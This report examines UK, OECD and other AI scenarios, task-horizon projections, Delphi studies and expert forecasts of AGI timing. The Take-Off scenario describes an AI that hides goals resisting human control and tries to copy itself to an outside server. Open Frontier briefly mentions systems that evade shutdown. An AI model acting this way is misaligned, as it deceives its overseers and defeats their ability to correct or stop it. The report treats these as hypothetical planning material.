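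Each judgement that two outcomes cannot coexist eliminates 8 of the 32 scenarios, because it fixes two of the five uncertainties and leaves three free (2³ = 8). Two such judgements eliminate at most 16, so a team that relied only on pairs would need at least three to get down to 13. The written account of the method gives the totals but not the individual judgements, so outsiders can't tell which judgement eliminated which scenario.

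The 2026 report discusses a pair of variables that shows how the test works: how widely firms adopt AI and how many workers it displaces. Low adoption clearly fits with low displacement, and high adoption with high displacement. High adoption also fits with low displacement if AI mainly helps people do their jobs or firms use it to produce more with the same staff. Low adoption with high displacement looks contradictory, because a firm can hardly replace its staff with a system it doesn't use, so an analyst would probably rule it out.

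That verdict is open to doubt. The Government Office for Science points out that uneven adoption could still displace many workers. If a few large employers automated their call centres, national adoption would stay low while some towns lost thousands of jobs. A firm that avoided AI could also lose customers to a foreign rival that used it, and lay off staff as a result. The experts would have to define "high displacement" before they could answer, and making them do so is one of the main benefits of the exercise.

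The 2023 team treated effects on jobs as part of how widely people use AI, so it could not have run this test. After reviewers objected, the 2026 team made labour displacement a separate uncertainty. It also raised the adoption score of the job-loss scenario from 3 to 5, reasoning that displacement would become widespread only after a great many firms had adopted AI.

### The 2026 set

The new set has six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5, and three capability trajectories. On the first trajectory, progress slows and AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. On the second, progress continues and AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. On the third, progress takes off and AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The first two trajectories have two scenarios each and the third has one.

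| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score is good on some axes and bad on others. A 5 for security means that AI systems behave as intended and misuse is limited, while a 5 for displacement means that AI replaces large numbers of workers. The scores are also rough. For example, Slow Burn scores 2 for access in an annex but 3 in the narrative.

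The scale covers only what the team thought plausible by 2030, so even a capability score of 1 means AI systems substantially more capable than those of 2026, and an adoption score of 1 means widespread use. In three of the five scenarios, AI reaches or passes something close to AGI by 2030. The team advises policymakers not to fixate on that threshold, because AGI has no agreed precise definition and AI could transform society before reaching it.

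The two middle scenarios are the most useful to compare because the Government Office for Science describes their AI systems in almost identical words. In both, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks, including projects that would take an experienced person a month or longer. In Augmented Growth, firms keep people involved in most tasks, partly for legal and social reasons and partly because computing power is scarce. New jobs appear, unemployment stays stable, and real wages grow as they last did in the 2000s.

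In Transformation Economy, firms automate many of the same jobs outright, and only half of the displaced workers find new ones. Unemployment rises to recession levels. Britain loses most of the growth it might have expected because people without wages spend less and profits flow to two dominant American companies. The OBR's falling-wages scenario doesn't cover this combination, since it holds GDP at its baseline level. A finance ministry could therefore forecast AI capabilities correctly and still make a large error in its forecast of tax revenue.

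Slow Burn and Open Frontier also have the same capability score. They differ mainly in the role of open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. In Open Frontier, these models are nearly as good as the best commercial systems, so small firms can adopt AI cheaply and other countries depend less on the United States. Criminals benefit too, because they can easily remove the safeguards. Operators also occasionally lose control of systems that then gather resources and evade shutdown, so the team evidently did not think that slow progress guarantees safety.

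### Slow Burn and Take-Off

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because computing power is scarce, current designs reach their limits and good data on specialised work is hard to find. Even so, AI systems write nearly all code. They outperform experts in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as software and cybersecurity, and handle clearly defined office tasks about as well as a competent assistant. They remain poor at producing original ideas, handling open-ended projects and retaining what they learn on the job.

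A fall in AI share prices in 2028 bankrupts many start-ups and temporarily slows the British economy, without causing a recession. Firms restrict what AI systems may do because they worry about reliability and legal liability, and populist parties campaign against the technology. AI mainly displaces workers in the most junior and routine roles, in sectors such as customer service and accountancy. Defenders generally keep up with AI-assisted cyberattacks, but fake audio and video seriously damage people's trust in what they see online.

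Take-Off starts from a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next. From 2029, the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The leading American companies merge into a public-private partnership that controls the best systems. Britain and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance get limited access several months after the US government, and the public waits several months more. China nationalises its AI sector and stays close behind. The race leads governments and companies to neglect safety.

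During training, the leading system acquires goals that make it resist human control, and its developers do not notice. It hides these goals so well that its operators dismiss the warning signs, including a leaked memo suggesting that it tried to copy itself to an outside server. By then it controls critical systems. Meanwhile, British economic growth matches that of the post-war boom, and unemployment rises above recession levels. Investment and spending by the rich keep the economy growing while millions lose income.

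Unlike the Government Office for Science, the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) left growth at the rate of the post-war boom out of its fiscal scenarios. This difference partly reflects their purposes. The Government Office for Science wanted policymakers to consider a wider range of outcomes, whereas the OBR has to produce figures that the Treasury can use for budgeting.

### How fast firms would have to move

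The British team compared the pace of AI adoption in most of its scenarios with that of an earlier technology. In Slow Burn, firms adopt AI at about the pace of electrification in the early twentieth century, and only a small proportion have integrated it successfully by 2030. In Open Frontier, adoption follows the pace of the internet in the early 2000s, and a sizeable minority of firms have integrated AI. In Augmented Growth, it follows the pace of smartphones in the 2010s, and about half of businesses have adopted AI. The team describes the pace in Transformation Economy and Take-Off as unprecedented, and most businesses use AI in both.

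In 2026 about one in four British firms used AI, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees did. On the smartphone path, the number of firms using AI would roughly double in four years. But smartphones are a doubtful guide to how firms behave, because a person can buy a phone and use it the same day, while an insurer that wants AI to handle claims has to change its procedures, software and contracts. The electrification precedent has the opposite problem, because electric motors took decades to spread through American factories and four years at that pace would bring little change.

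The speed of the two most disruptive scenarios has the least historical support. In both, the crucial AI systems arrive in 2029 and cause large, sudden job losses by 2030, leaving employers a year or two to reorganise. The Government Office for Science lists the conditions that such a fast transition would require. Computing power and the efficiency of AI training would have to keep growing exponentially, and an AI system would have to cost much less than an employee. Britain would need continued access to foreign models. Organisations and their staff would have to change how they work, and neither governments nor an angry public could obstruct the transition.

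### The OECD's four trajectories

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), describes how capable AI might be by 2030 and mostly leaves aside its social effects. Of RAND's three stages of arrival, it covers capability, while the British team also covers deployment and transformation. It draws on information available up to October 2025 and interviews with nine specialists in computer science and robotics.

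Each of the four trajectories has a historical precedent. In "Progress Stalls", AI stays near its 2025 level, much as airliners stopped getting faster after 1960. They levelled off at about 500 knots because drag increases sharply near the speed of sound. "Progress Slows" resembles antibiotic discovery, which flourished from the 1940s to the 1960s and then slowed once researchers had found most of what their methods could easily find. "Progress Continues" resembles Moore's law, under which the computing power of chips doubled roughly every two years for five decades. "Progress Accelerates" resembles DNA sequencing, whose cost fell at an increasing rate as new methods replaced old ones. Technologies have followed all four paths, which is a reason not to assume that a trend must continue or must end, but these cases provide no evidence about which path AI will take.

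Hobbs and colleagues describe each trajectory by scoring AI systems on nine abilities, including language, creativity and physical manipulation, with 5 being roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every ability. If progress continues, AI systems reach 4 on six abilities by 2030 but only 3 on social interaction, physical manipulation and robotics. If progress accelerates, they reach 5 on everything except physical manipulation and robotics.

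Two variants of each trajectory allow for more uneven progress. In "Digital-Only AI", for instance, systems become very good at office work but remain poor at physical tasks. That variant would matter to a labour ministry because it threatens accountants far more than plumbers, a difference an average score would not show.

### Extending the task horizon

An annex to the OECD paper quantifies the trajectories by extending a trend in task horizons. For software engineering, it uses a starting task horizon of 137 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate and a doubling time of seven months. For web navigation (using real websites to achieve a goal), it uses a starting horizon of 2.5 minutes and a doubling time of five months. The results for mid-2030 vary widely.

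| Trajectory | Assumption about the trend | Software engineering | Web navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | One more doubling, then a plateau | 4 hours | 4 minutes |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | 1 hour |
| Continues | The doubling time stays the same | 24 days | 14 days |
| Accelerates | Each doubling is 10% faster | Over 1 month | Over 1 month |

The software figure for "Continues", 24 days, is easy to reproduce. Eight doublings of seven months each take 56 months, from late 2025 to mid-2030, and turn 137 minutes into about 585 hours (137 minutes × 2⁸). That is 24 days of 24 hours each, but more than three months of 40-hour weeks, so "24 days" considerably understates the result for anyone who thinks in working days.

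If each doubling takes 30 per cent longer than the last, the first four take 7, 9.1, 11.8 and 15.4 months, or about 43 months in total, and a fifth would take another 20. The task horizon therefore doubles between four and five times by mid-2030 instead of eight, which lowers the projected horizon from 24 days to 2.

If the first doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the total time for an unlimited number of doublings is 7 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 70 months. The task horizon would then become infinite in the second half of 2031. By mid-2030 it would already have doubled about 15 times and reached roughly forty years of full-time work, which the table reports only as more than a month. The formula ignores every physical limit on research, so these results should not be taken literally, but they show how extreme a modest-sounding assumption can become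 after a few years.

The starting point matters less than the growth rate. The annex also gives GPT-5's software task horizon as 217 minutes, probably a mistake for 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes). If 217 were correct, every software figure based on GPT-5's horizon would be 58 per cent higher, but that is less than five months of progress at the current doubling time.

The "Stalls" figure was already out of date when the OECD published the paper in February 2026. The Government Office for Science reports that METR put the software task horizon of the best systems at about 12 hours that month, three times the level at which the "Stalls" trajectory levels off for the rest of the decade. On the "Continues" path, AI would not have reached 12 hours until about spring 2027. Progress could still stall, but from a higher level. The comparison covers only software tasks at a 50 per cent success rate,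 so it does not show that AI is ahead of schedule on the annex's six other kinds of task, such as web navigation.

The British scenarios have no equivalent of "Progress Stalls", because their scale starts above the level of 2026. A department that used only the British set would never test a policy against a plateau in which AI stops improving and only its use spreads. That omission could be expensive for a government deciding how many power lines to build for data centres.

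Agreement between the British and OECD studies is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the two are not fully independent. The British team thanks Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, among its outside reviewers and advisers. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed a researcher from the UK's AI Security Institute, which helped produce the British scenarios. Both studies also use METR's data.

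### One story with dates

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, tells a single story in dated steps. AI systems take over AI research at a fictional American company and soon far surpass people. The story splits into two outcomes only near the end. It also gives numerical estimates for the steps, such as how many times faster AI research goes with the help of AI systems.

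The British team chose its end states first and then asked how the world might reach them, so its scenarios contain few events before 2028. Take-Off describes automated research triggering rapid improvement, but doesn't specify how large the first gains are or how long each round takes. This makes the British scenarios much harder to prove wrong than a dated story, which has to supply those details. Critics can dispute particular numbers in a dated story, and after a few months anyone can compare it with what happened.

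A long story with this much detail is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the previous ones have happened, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Readers often find a story more convincing when it has vivid detail, even though every added detail makes it less likely. A story can still be useful without being exactly right. If the events of *AI 2027* happened three years late, a security ministry would have been glad of the warning, but it would have been unwise to build its whole plan on the original dates.

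### What the scenarios can and cannot show

Scenarios are most useful for showing what a plan depends on. In a hypothetical example, the British government wants to train thousands of school leavers for junior accounting jobs. In Slow Burn, accountancy is among the sectors that AI affects most, and firms cut their most junior roles. In Open Frontier, finance and professional services firms lay off junior staff. In Transformation Economy and Take-Off, entry-level recruitment collapses in many sectors. Augmented Growth is milder, but AI still displaces people who do routine work. Officials would learn that their plan relies on junior jobs that become scarcer in nearly every scenario, and could redesign the training around checking and directing AI systems.

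Even if junior accounting jobs disappear in all five scenarios, that does not make their disappearance almost certain. The same small team wrote all five from the same evidence, so a feature they share may be a shared assumption. This problem affects a key finding of the Government Office for Science's 2026 report, that AI capabilities will continue to increase. Capabilities had to increase in every scenario because the team set the bottom of the capability scale above the current level. The finding may well be right, but the support for it has to come from the team's research and its consultation of experts.

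Counting the Government Office for Science's scenarios doesn't give probabilities. Unemployment reaches recession levels in two of the five, but that does not make it 40 per cent likely. Experts voted for a varied set of scenarios in 2023, and the 2026 team kept the themes of most of them and added Augmented Growth to make the set more balanced. Replacing Open Frontier with a second optimistic scenario would have raised the proportion of good outcomes without making them more likely. The Office put estimates of likelihood outside the scope of its work, so a minister who could afford to prepare for only two of the five futures would have to get them elsewhere.

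In the OECD paper, Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities, but they report that the experts they consulted mostly expected capabilities in line with "Slows" or "Continues". All of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible, which for some included superintelligence by 2030. Others doubted that AI would match people even within decades. Readers can reasonably treat the two middle trajectories as the central view of a small group with little confidence in its predictions.

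The small number of scenarios also makes it hard to separate causes. Six uncertainties with five scores each allow 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations, and the British set contains five. Take-Off, the only scenario with a capability score above 3, also has the lowest possible scores for security and cooperation and the highest for displacement. If a policy fails in Take-Off, its designers can't tell whether superhuman AI, hidden goals, mass unemployment or the arms race caused the failure. The set contains no future in which AI takes off and remains under control. The nearest scenario from 2023 had a safety score of 4, which the 2026 team cut to 1. Departments that want to plan for sudden abundance with well-behaved AI have to write that scenario themselves.

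Excluding British policy also makes the scenarios less realistic. There is a good reason to exclude it, since officials can't test a policy in a world where the government has already adopted it. But if unemployment reached recession levels within a year, Parliament would almost certainly act, so a Transformation Economy in which Britain does nothing is more a test environment than a plausible future. The Government Office for Science acknowledged this in its first report, calling it implausible that the UK government would do nothing before 2030.

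Other governments can still act in the scenarios. The US government takes control of access to the best systems in Take-Off, and the Chinese government nationalises the country's AI companies. The exclusion is also not consistent. In Augmented Growth, the Five Eyes countries, which include Britain, agree on safety standards with other allies. AI also transforms public services in that scenario, which is hard to imagine unless British departments and hospitals decide to buy it. A department using Augmented Growth to test its plans should check whether the scenario already assumes some of the policy the department wants to propose.

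Few people decide which futures governments study. More than 70 experts contributed to the 2023 set, but the team's account of the vote doesn't include the number of voters. For the 2026 set, the team ran workshops with government departments and named sixteen outside reviewers and advisers. The OECD chose all nine of its interviewees for their technical knowledge, although a larger expert group later reviewed the trajectories. Technical experts are a sensible choice for judging what AI systems will be able to do, but they have no special knowledge of how quickly a hospital will trust such systems or how voters will react to layoffs. Those questions matter at least as much in the British scenarios.

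The 2023 team commissioned research on how the public saw its five scenarios. Participants put safety ahead of capability and found the risks easier to imagine than the benefits. The experts had already chosen the scenarios, so participants could comment on them but not add others.

### The years after 2030

The British team follows each scenario with an "Outlook to 2040" of three to five short paragraphs. It does not score these outlooks, and it warns that outcomes become significantly more uncertain over that period. The OECD trajectories stop at 2030. Long-term studies cover later decades but treat AI as one technology among many. The US National Intelligence Council looked ahead to 2040, the UK Ministry of Defence to 2055 and the OBR to the 2070s. Planners therefore have only a few paragraphs of AI-focused analysis for the 2030s, because the detailed projections for that decade mostly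 give AI little attention.

The outlooks are some of the most important material for long-term planning because a scenario that looks comfortable in 2030 may be the most disruptive by 2040. In Transformation Economy and Take-Off, the team considers it increasingly likely that machines will be able to do physical work on a large scale by 2040, which would threaten the manual and caring jobs that displaced office workers had moved into. In Augmented Growth, the legal and social habits that kept people involved in most tasks may weaken, and unemployment could then rise after all. Slow Burn could end with a sudden breakthrough for which institutions are unprepared. A pension planner who chose a scenario for its 2030 scores could easily be misled.

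Economists have partly combined the two kinds of study. Dynan and colleagues carry their AI scenarios forward thirty years, and the OBR extends its falling-wages scenario to 2075. However, both represent AI as a change in productivity, employment or the distribution of income, and neither describes what AI systems can do or when they become able to do it. Britain's health department has instead extended three of the 2026 scenarios further ahead for its own planning.

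In the government's Augmented Growth scenario, the British economy could grow by as much as a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9 per cent a year. At the OBR's baseline rate of 1.5 per cent a year, it would grow by 16 per cent over ten years. The OBR's higher-productivity scenario adds 0.4 percentage points a year, which would raise the total to about 21 per cent. On this rough comparison, the government's more optimistic AI scenario is well above the range the OBR uses to test the public finances.

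Connecting the near term to later decades would be difficult with scenarios alone. If each of five scenarios for 2030 had five continuations to 2035, and each of those had five more to 2040, a department would face 125 futures. It could avoid this by considering what AI can do separately from when it can do it. Hobbs and colleagues observe that their trajectories could play out over other periods. For example, AI might advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau, and some experts who expect slow progress before 2030 still expect the abilities described in "Accelerates" in later decades.

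A pensions ministry could do the same with Transformation Economy and ask what would happen to its contribution rules if those job losses came in 2030, 2038 or 2050. A worker aged 25 in 2026 would be 29, 37 or 49. At 29 she would have paid few contributions and might have to start again in another kind of work, while at 49 she would have more than two decades of contributions but less time to retrain. The ministry already has population projections for all three years, so it knows roughly how many people would be in each position.

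## Expert surveys, Delphi panels and dated forecasts

A pensions ministry that tests its contribution rules against mass job losses in 2030, 2038 and 2050 will want to know how likely each date is. Nobody can measure that, so officials rely on people's judgement. They can survey experts once, consult a forecasting platform, or run a Delphi study, in which experts see each other's answers and revise their own. The results differ by decades, depending on whom the organisers ask and how they word the question.

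### How a Delphi study works

The organisers of a Delphi study send every panellist the same questions. The panellists answer separately and explain their reasoning. The organisers then circulate the answers and reasons anonymously and ask everybody to reconsider, usually for two or three rounds. Anonymity encourages panellists to judge an argument on its merits rather than on its author's reputation.

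*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a recent Delphi study of 272 experts, run in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, the researchers gave the panel histograms of the ratings, along with the written comments and a summary of them. For ratings on a five-point scale, they counted the panel as agreeing only if at least 90 per cent of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent were exactly on it. For answers that formed a continuous distribution, they reported the distribution and its mean without applying a test for agreement. Forecast dates for AGI also form a continuous distribution, so a Delphi study of AI timelines would be more likely to produce a spread of years than a single agreed year.

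Suppose five panellists first answer 2030, 2035, 2045, 2060 and 2090. The one who chose 2090 explains that robots will stay clumsy for decades, and two others realise that the question covers physical work. In the next round the answers are 2035, 2040, 2045, 2055 and 2070. The range has shrunk from 60 years to 35, and the median is still 2045. The panel has usefully cleared up a misunderstanding, but the narrower range does not make 2045 more likely to be right. Some people also move towards the group because they dislike being outliers.

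*The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025), which concerns health care and applied science, lists several weaknesses of Delphi studies and similar methods. Organisers define consensus inconsistently, seldom show how they combined the experts' reasoning, and lose the conditions experts attach to their answers. Losing the conditions would matter a lot for AI timelines, because "2035 if chip supplies hold up" is a different forecast from "2035".

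A one-off survey can reach thousands of people and keeps their answers independent, but respondents learn nothing from one another. On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, users can change their forecasts whenever they like, and the platform combines them and scores them once the answer is known. Sarma and colleagues note that platforms reflect news faster than annual surveys and have a good record on short-term questions. Scoring is much less effective for distant events, since a user may wait decades for a score. In real-money markets, a wealthy participant can also move the price of a question that few others trade.

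### A Delphi study on AGI

*Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) is a Delphi study by the Millennium Project, an international network of foresight practitioners. The network first put 22 questions to 55 AGI experts. It then used their answers to write a questionnaire for a much broader panel, because it also wanted to hear from diplomats, lawyers and ethicists. It defined AGI as a general-purpose system that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on novel problems about as well as people or better.

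This was a "real-time" Delphi, which has no rounds. From 15 November to 31 December 2023, participants could return as often as they liked to read other people's comments and edit their own answers. This is quicker than the classic method, but anyone who answered on the first day and never came back effectively took an ordinary survey. 338 people from 65 countries signed in, and 229 answered at least one question.

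All twelve questions were about how to govern AGI, not when it would arrive. In one, participants rated ideas for a United Nations agency that would certify countries' licensing systems. The most popular was a way to turn off an AGI that breaks its operating rules, and 70 per cent rated it 9 or 10 out of 10. Only 29 per cent gave that rating to continuous auditing through software embedded in the AGI. Commenters warned that somebody could trigger an off switch by mistake or use it as a route of attack.

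The panel agreed much less about institutions. It rated five models of global governance, and between 41 and 51 per cent of participants thought each would be highly effective. If all 229 people rated every model, the most and least popular were about 23 people apart. A system built around a UN agency got 47 per cent, and a decentralised AGI that nobody owns got 45 per cent. The five percentages add up to 226, so the average participant rated more than two models highly effective. The study is a good catalogue of options and objections, but a government could not use it to choose between the models.

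### Current estimates

Planners who need dates have to look at surveys and forecasts. AI Impacts, a research group, ran the largest survey in 2023, with 2,778 authors who had presented at leading AI conferences, according to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. A journal published the results in October 2025, so they look more recent than they are.

The Forecasting Research Institute has questioned a standing panel since June 2025, whose experts include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. It also questions superforecasters, most of whom earned the title by finishing in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The latest figures on AGI are in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

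| Source | When people answered | What has to happen | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | For any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
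| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Metaculus, from Sarma and colleagues | Early 2026 | AI meets the platform's own criteria for AGI | Median about 2033 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, from Sarma and colleagues | Late 2025 | AGI | About 2030 |

Under the Forecasting Research Institute's demanding definition, an AGI system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A system that a company kept to itself would not count, however capable, so a security ministry would need to plan for an earlier date than the panel's.

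The panel's median of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. The chance of that is 80 per cent, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5). The experts put the conditional chance at 75 per cent by 2065, so the date with even odds overall is in the late 2050s. These estimates are approximate because they treat the medians of many people's answers as one person's beliefs.

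Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In late 2025, he moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the project's November 2026 update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a rapid feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems. It is a different event from AGI, so the two dates are not directly comparable.

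### How the question and the sample move the date

The median answers to the two AI Impacts questions were 69 years apart. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation of labour also requires economic deployment. But the question was about when machines "could be built" to do the work, which excludes deployment. Respondents may have been thinking about deployment anyway, or may feel that a job involves more than its individual tasks.

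*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) describes the same inconsistency in a 2016 survey. The table gives the median wait, counted from the year of each survey.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 45 years | 120 years | 75 years |
| 2022 | 38 years | 142 years | 104 years |
| 2023 | 24 years | 93 years | 69 years |

The 2047 and 2116 dates are forecasts for different questions, so a planner who quotes only one is also choosing which question to consider. Averaging them would be worse, because the result would not be a forecast for either question.

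Smaller differences in wording also affect forecasts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed people at AI conferences in 2018, and the median respondent gave even odds that AI could do 90 per cent of paid human tasks within 25 years, but 99 per cent only within 50. Surveys can also ask either for the probability of an event by a fixed year or for the year by which it reaches a fixed probability. Sarma and colleagues report that such changes in framing can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

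It is hard to judge how strict the definition behind the Metaculus date is. Sarma and colleagues consider the platform's criteria easier to meet than many common definitions of AGI. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, call them relatively demanding because they include robotics. Both descriptions are reasonable. A short list of tests is easier to pass than a requirement to perform every task, but a system that does excellent office work would still fail if it could not control a robot.

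The choice of respondents also matters. In the 2018 survey, people at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than people at two general AI conferences. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that a 2025 forecasting survey had a median of 2030 for machines that outperform people at every cognitive task. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the respondents as mostly junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. The definition Epoch AI quotes is almost the same as the one AI Impacts used, and Epoch AI thinks it seems to include robotics, yet the median is 17 years earlier than in the AI Impacts survey. Some of that difference may reflect progress between 2023 and 2025, but more recent surveys don't always give earlier dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed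 experts in 2026 about a narrower range of work, and they still gave a later date than the AI researchers surveyed in 2023.

### From estimates to a planning window

Foresight bodies have to turn these dates into something a government can use. Negele and colleagues, from RAND, the Centre for Future Generations and several universities, did this for Europe. They reviewed about 300 sources and, using the same definition of AGI as this report, concluded that it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier.

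Negele and colleagues started with Benjamin Todd's review of existing forecasts, which covered company leaders, AI researchers, Metaculus and two groups of skilled forecasters. The company leaders mostly expected AGI within two to five years. Negele and colleagues warned that these leaders have an incentive to be optimistic, but noted that they also see new systems before anyone else does. They concluded from Todd's evidence that AGI within 3 to 15 years is a real possibility. Counted from 2025, that is 2028 to 2040, close to the window they chose.

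A 2023 Epoch AI review combined forecasts of transformative AI. For forecasts from mathematical models, the combined probability of transformative AI was 8 per cent by 2030 and 27 per cent by 2050. For forecasts based on people's judgement, it was 25 per cent by 2030 and 57 per cent by 2050.

Next they looked for a bottleneck that would stop progress before AGI, in the three inputs to AI development:

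- Computing power for training the leading systems had grown about fivefold a year. They thought electricity and finance could slow this growth but probably not halt it soon.
- Training data had grown 3.6-fold a year, and developers had already used most of the good text on the internet. However, AI systems can now also learn from their own attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check.
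- Better algorithms had halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. Negele and colleagues found this the hardest input to predict, because good ideas may run out or AI systems may help to find more.

They found no single obstacle that made further rapid progress implausible, and settled on 2030 to 2040 "on balance", without a formula connecting the forecasts to that window. The bottleneck check also gives only limited support for the window, because the absence of a known obstacle does not show that the present methods lead to AGI.

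The window is a plausible period for AGI to arrive, but the forecasts cited here give it a low probability. A straight line between Epoch AI's figures for 2030 and 2050 implies about a 10 per cent chance of arrival between 2030 and 2040 in the model-based forecasts and about 16 per cent in the judgement-based ones. Those figures date from 2023 and many forecasters have since moved to earlier dates, but the Forecasting Research Institute's experts still implied only about a 20 per cent chance by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). The executive summary of the Centre for Future Generations' *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* describes the range as "one plausible scenario rather than a precise forecast". Negele and colleagues needed to show only that AGI by 2040 was likely enough for the European Commission to study. Their evidence supports that, but not a budget that assumes AGI will arrive by 2040 or one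 that assumes nothing will happen before 2030.

The order in which AI becomes able to do different kinds of work may matter more to a ministry than the range of forecast dates. Negele and colleagues describe four milestones that people call AGI: matching humans at AI research, at science more generally, at all cognitive work, and at all work including physical work. They think AI could plausibly reach them in that order. A ministry worried about construction jobs, for example, could wait for the last milestone.

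### RAND's ranking of signals

Sarma and colleagues rated six signals that people commonly use to judge AI timelines.

| Signal | Robustness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | More computing power does not guarantee more capable AI |
| Capital investment | High | Investors can be wrong |
| Timelines moving earlier | High | Definitions vary and the forecasters may be biased |
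| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | They may fail if AI methods change |
| Specific arrival dates | Low | Nobody has a track record, and small changes in assumptions move the date |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Experts do not agree, and nobody knows how fast AI will spread |

Scaling laws are regularities in how AI performance improves with more computing power and data. The ratings measure how consistent and independent each signal is, and RAND explicitly does not present them as ratings of accuracy. Investment can therefore rate highly without revealing when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues also point to a circularity, since the biggest investors are often the companies that make the boldest predictions. Each company may be spending partly because it fears that a competitor will reach AGI first.

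The direction of revisions is clear over several years but not from one year to the next. If RAND and Negele and colleagues are describing the same question, the Metaculus median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to 2031 in late 2024, and then to about 2033 in early 2026. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026 slightly raised their average rating of AI's impact by 2040, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale, which is in the same direction as the long trend.

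Planners should not assume that the next revision will be to an earlier date just because past revisions were. A forecaster who already expects to choose an earlier date next year has a reason to choose it now. A long run of revisions to earlier dates shows that progress repeatedly surprised forecasters, and perhaps that they adjusted too slowly.

### The dispute over probabilities

The British and OECD scenario teams did not assign probabilities to their scenarios. Scenario planners worry that a number makes a guess look like a measurement, and that officials will ignore any scenario with a low probability.

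Forecasters argue that planners who avoid numbers still give some futures more weight than others, without showing how much. Suppose a labour ministry could spend £10 million now on a retraining scheme that would save £100 million if machines took over most office work by 2040, and nothing otherwise. On average, the scheme saves more than it costs if the chance of such a takeover is above 10 per cent (10 ÷ 100). Officials who accept these figures and want the best average result, but still refuse to fund the scheme, are acting as if the chance were lower.

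This argument is sound, but it requires agreement on what the scheme would save, and under deep uncertainty people often dispute the savings as much as the odds. Officials who refuse the money may doubt the £100 million estimate, in which case we can't infer a particular probability from their decision.

Rough probabilities can still be enough for some decisions. If every credible estimate were above 10 per cent, the ministry could approve the scheme without choosing between them. If the scheme cost £40 million, the chance would have to exceed 40 per cent to justify it, and the decision would probably depend on which forecaster the ministry chose.

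Sarma and colleagues take a position between the two camps. They advise governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios and to prepare for futures that are plausible, consequential and demanding, without waiting for agreement on the odds. Defence planners already prepare this way for a conflict over Taiwan. But a government can't prepare fully for every plausible future, so it still has to decide how much to spend on each.

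The OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit builds scenarios and also runs collective forecasting exercises to identify disruptions that may occur in the coming years. The OECD expects the results to help governments assess the probability of different transformative changes and set priorities.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about AI can affect what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues explain that a prediction of early AGI can attract money and talent to the field, which may bring AGI closer. The same prediction can also persuade governments to regulate, which may delay it. A prediction that AGI is far off can discourage investment or make officials complacent.

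Moore's law is the best-known case of a forecast that helped fulfil itself. It began as an observation about computer chips, and the American semiconductor industry then used it as a baseline for its technology plans. Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the predicted pace. The forecast was useful partly because companies, suppliers and governments used it to coordinate.

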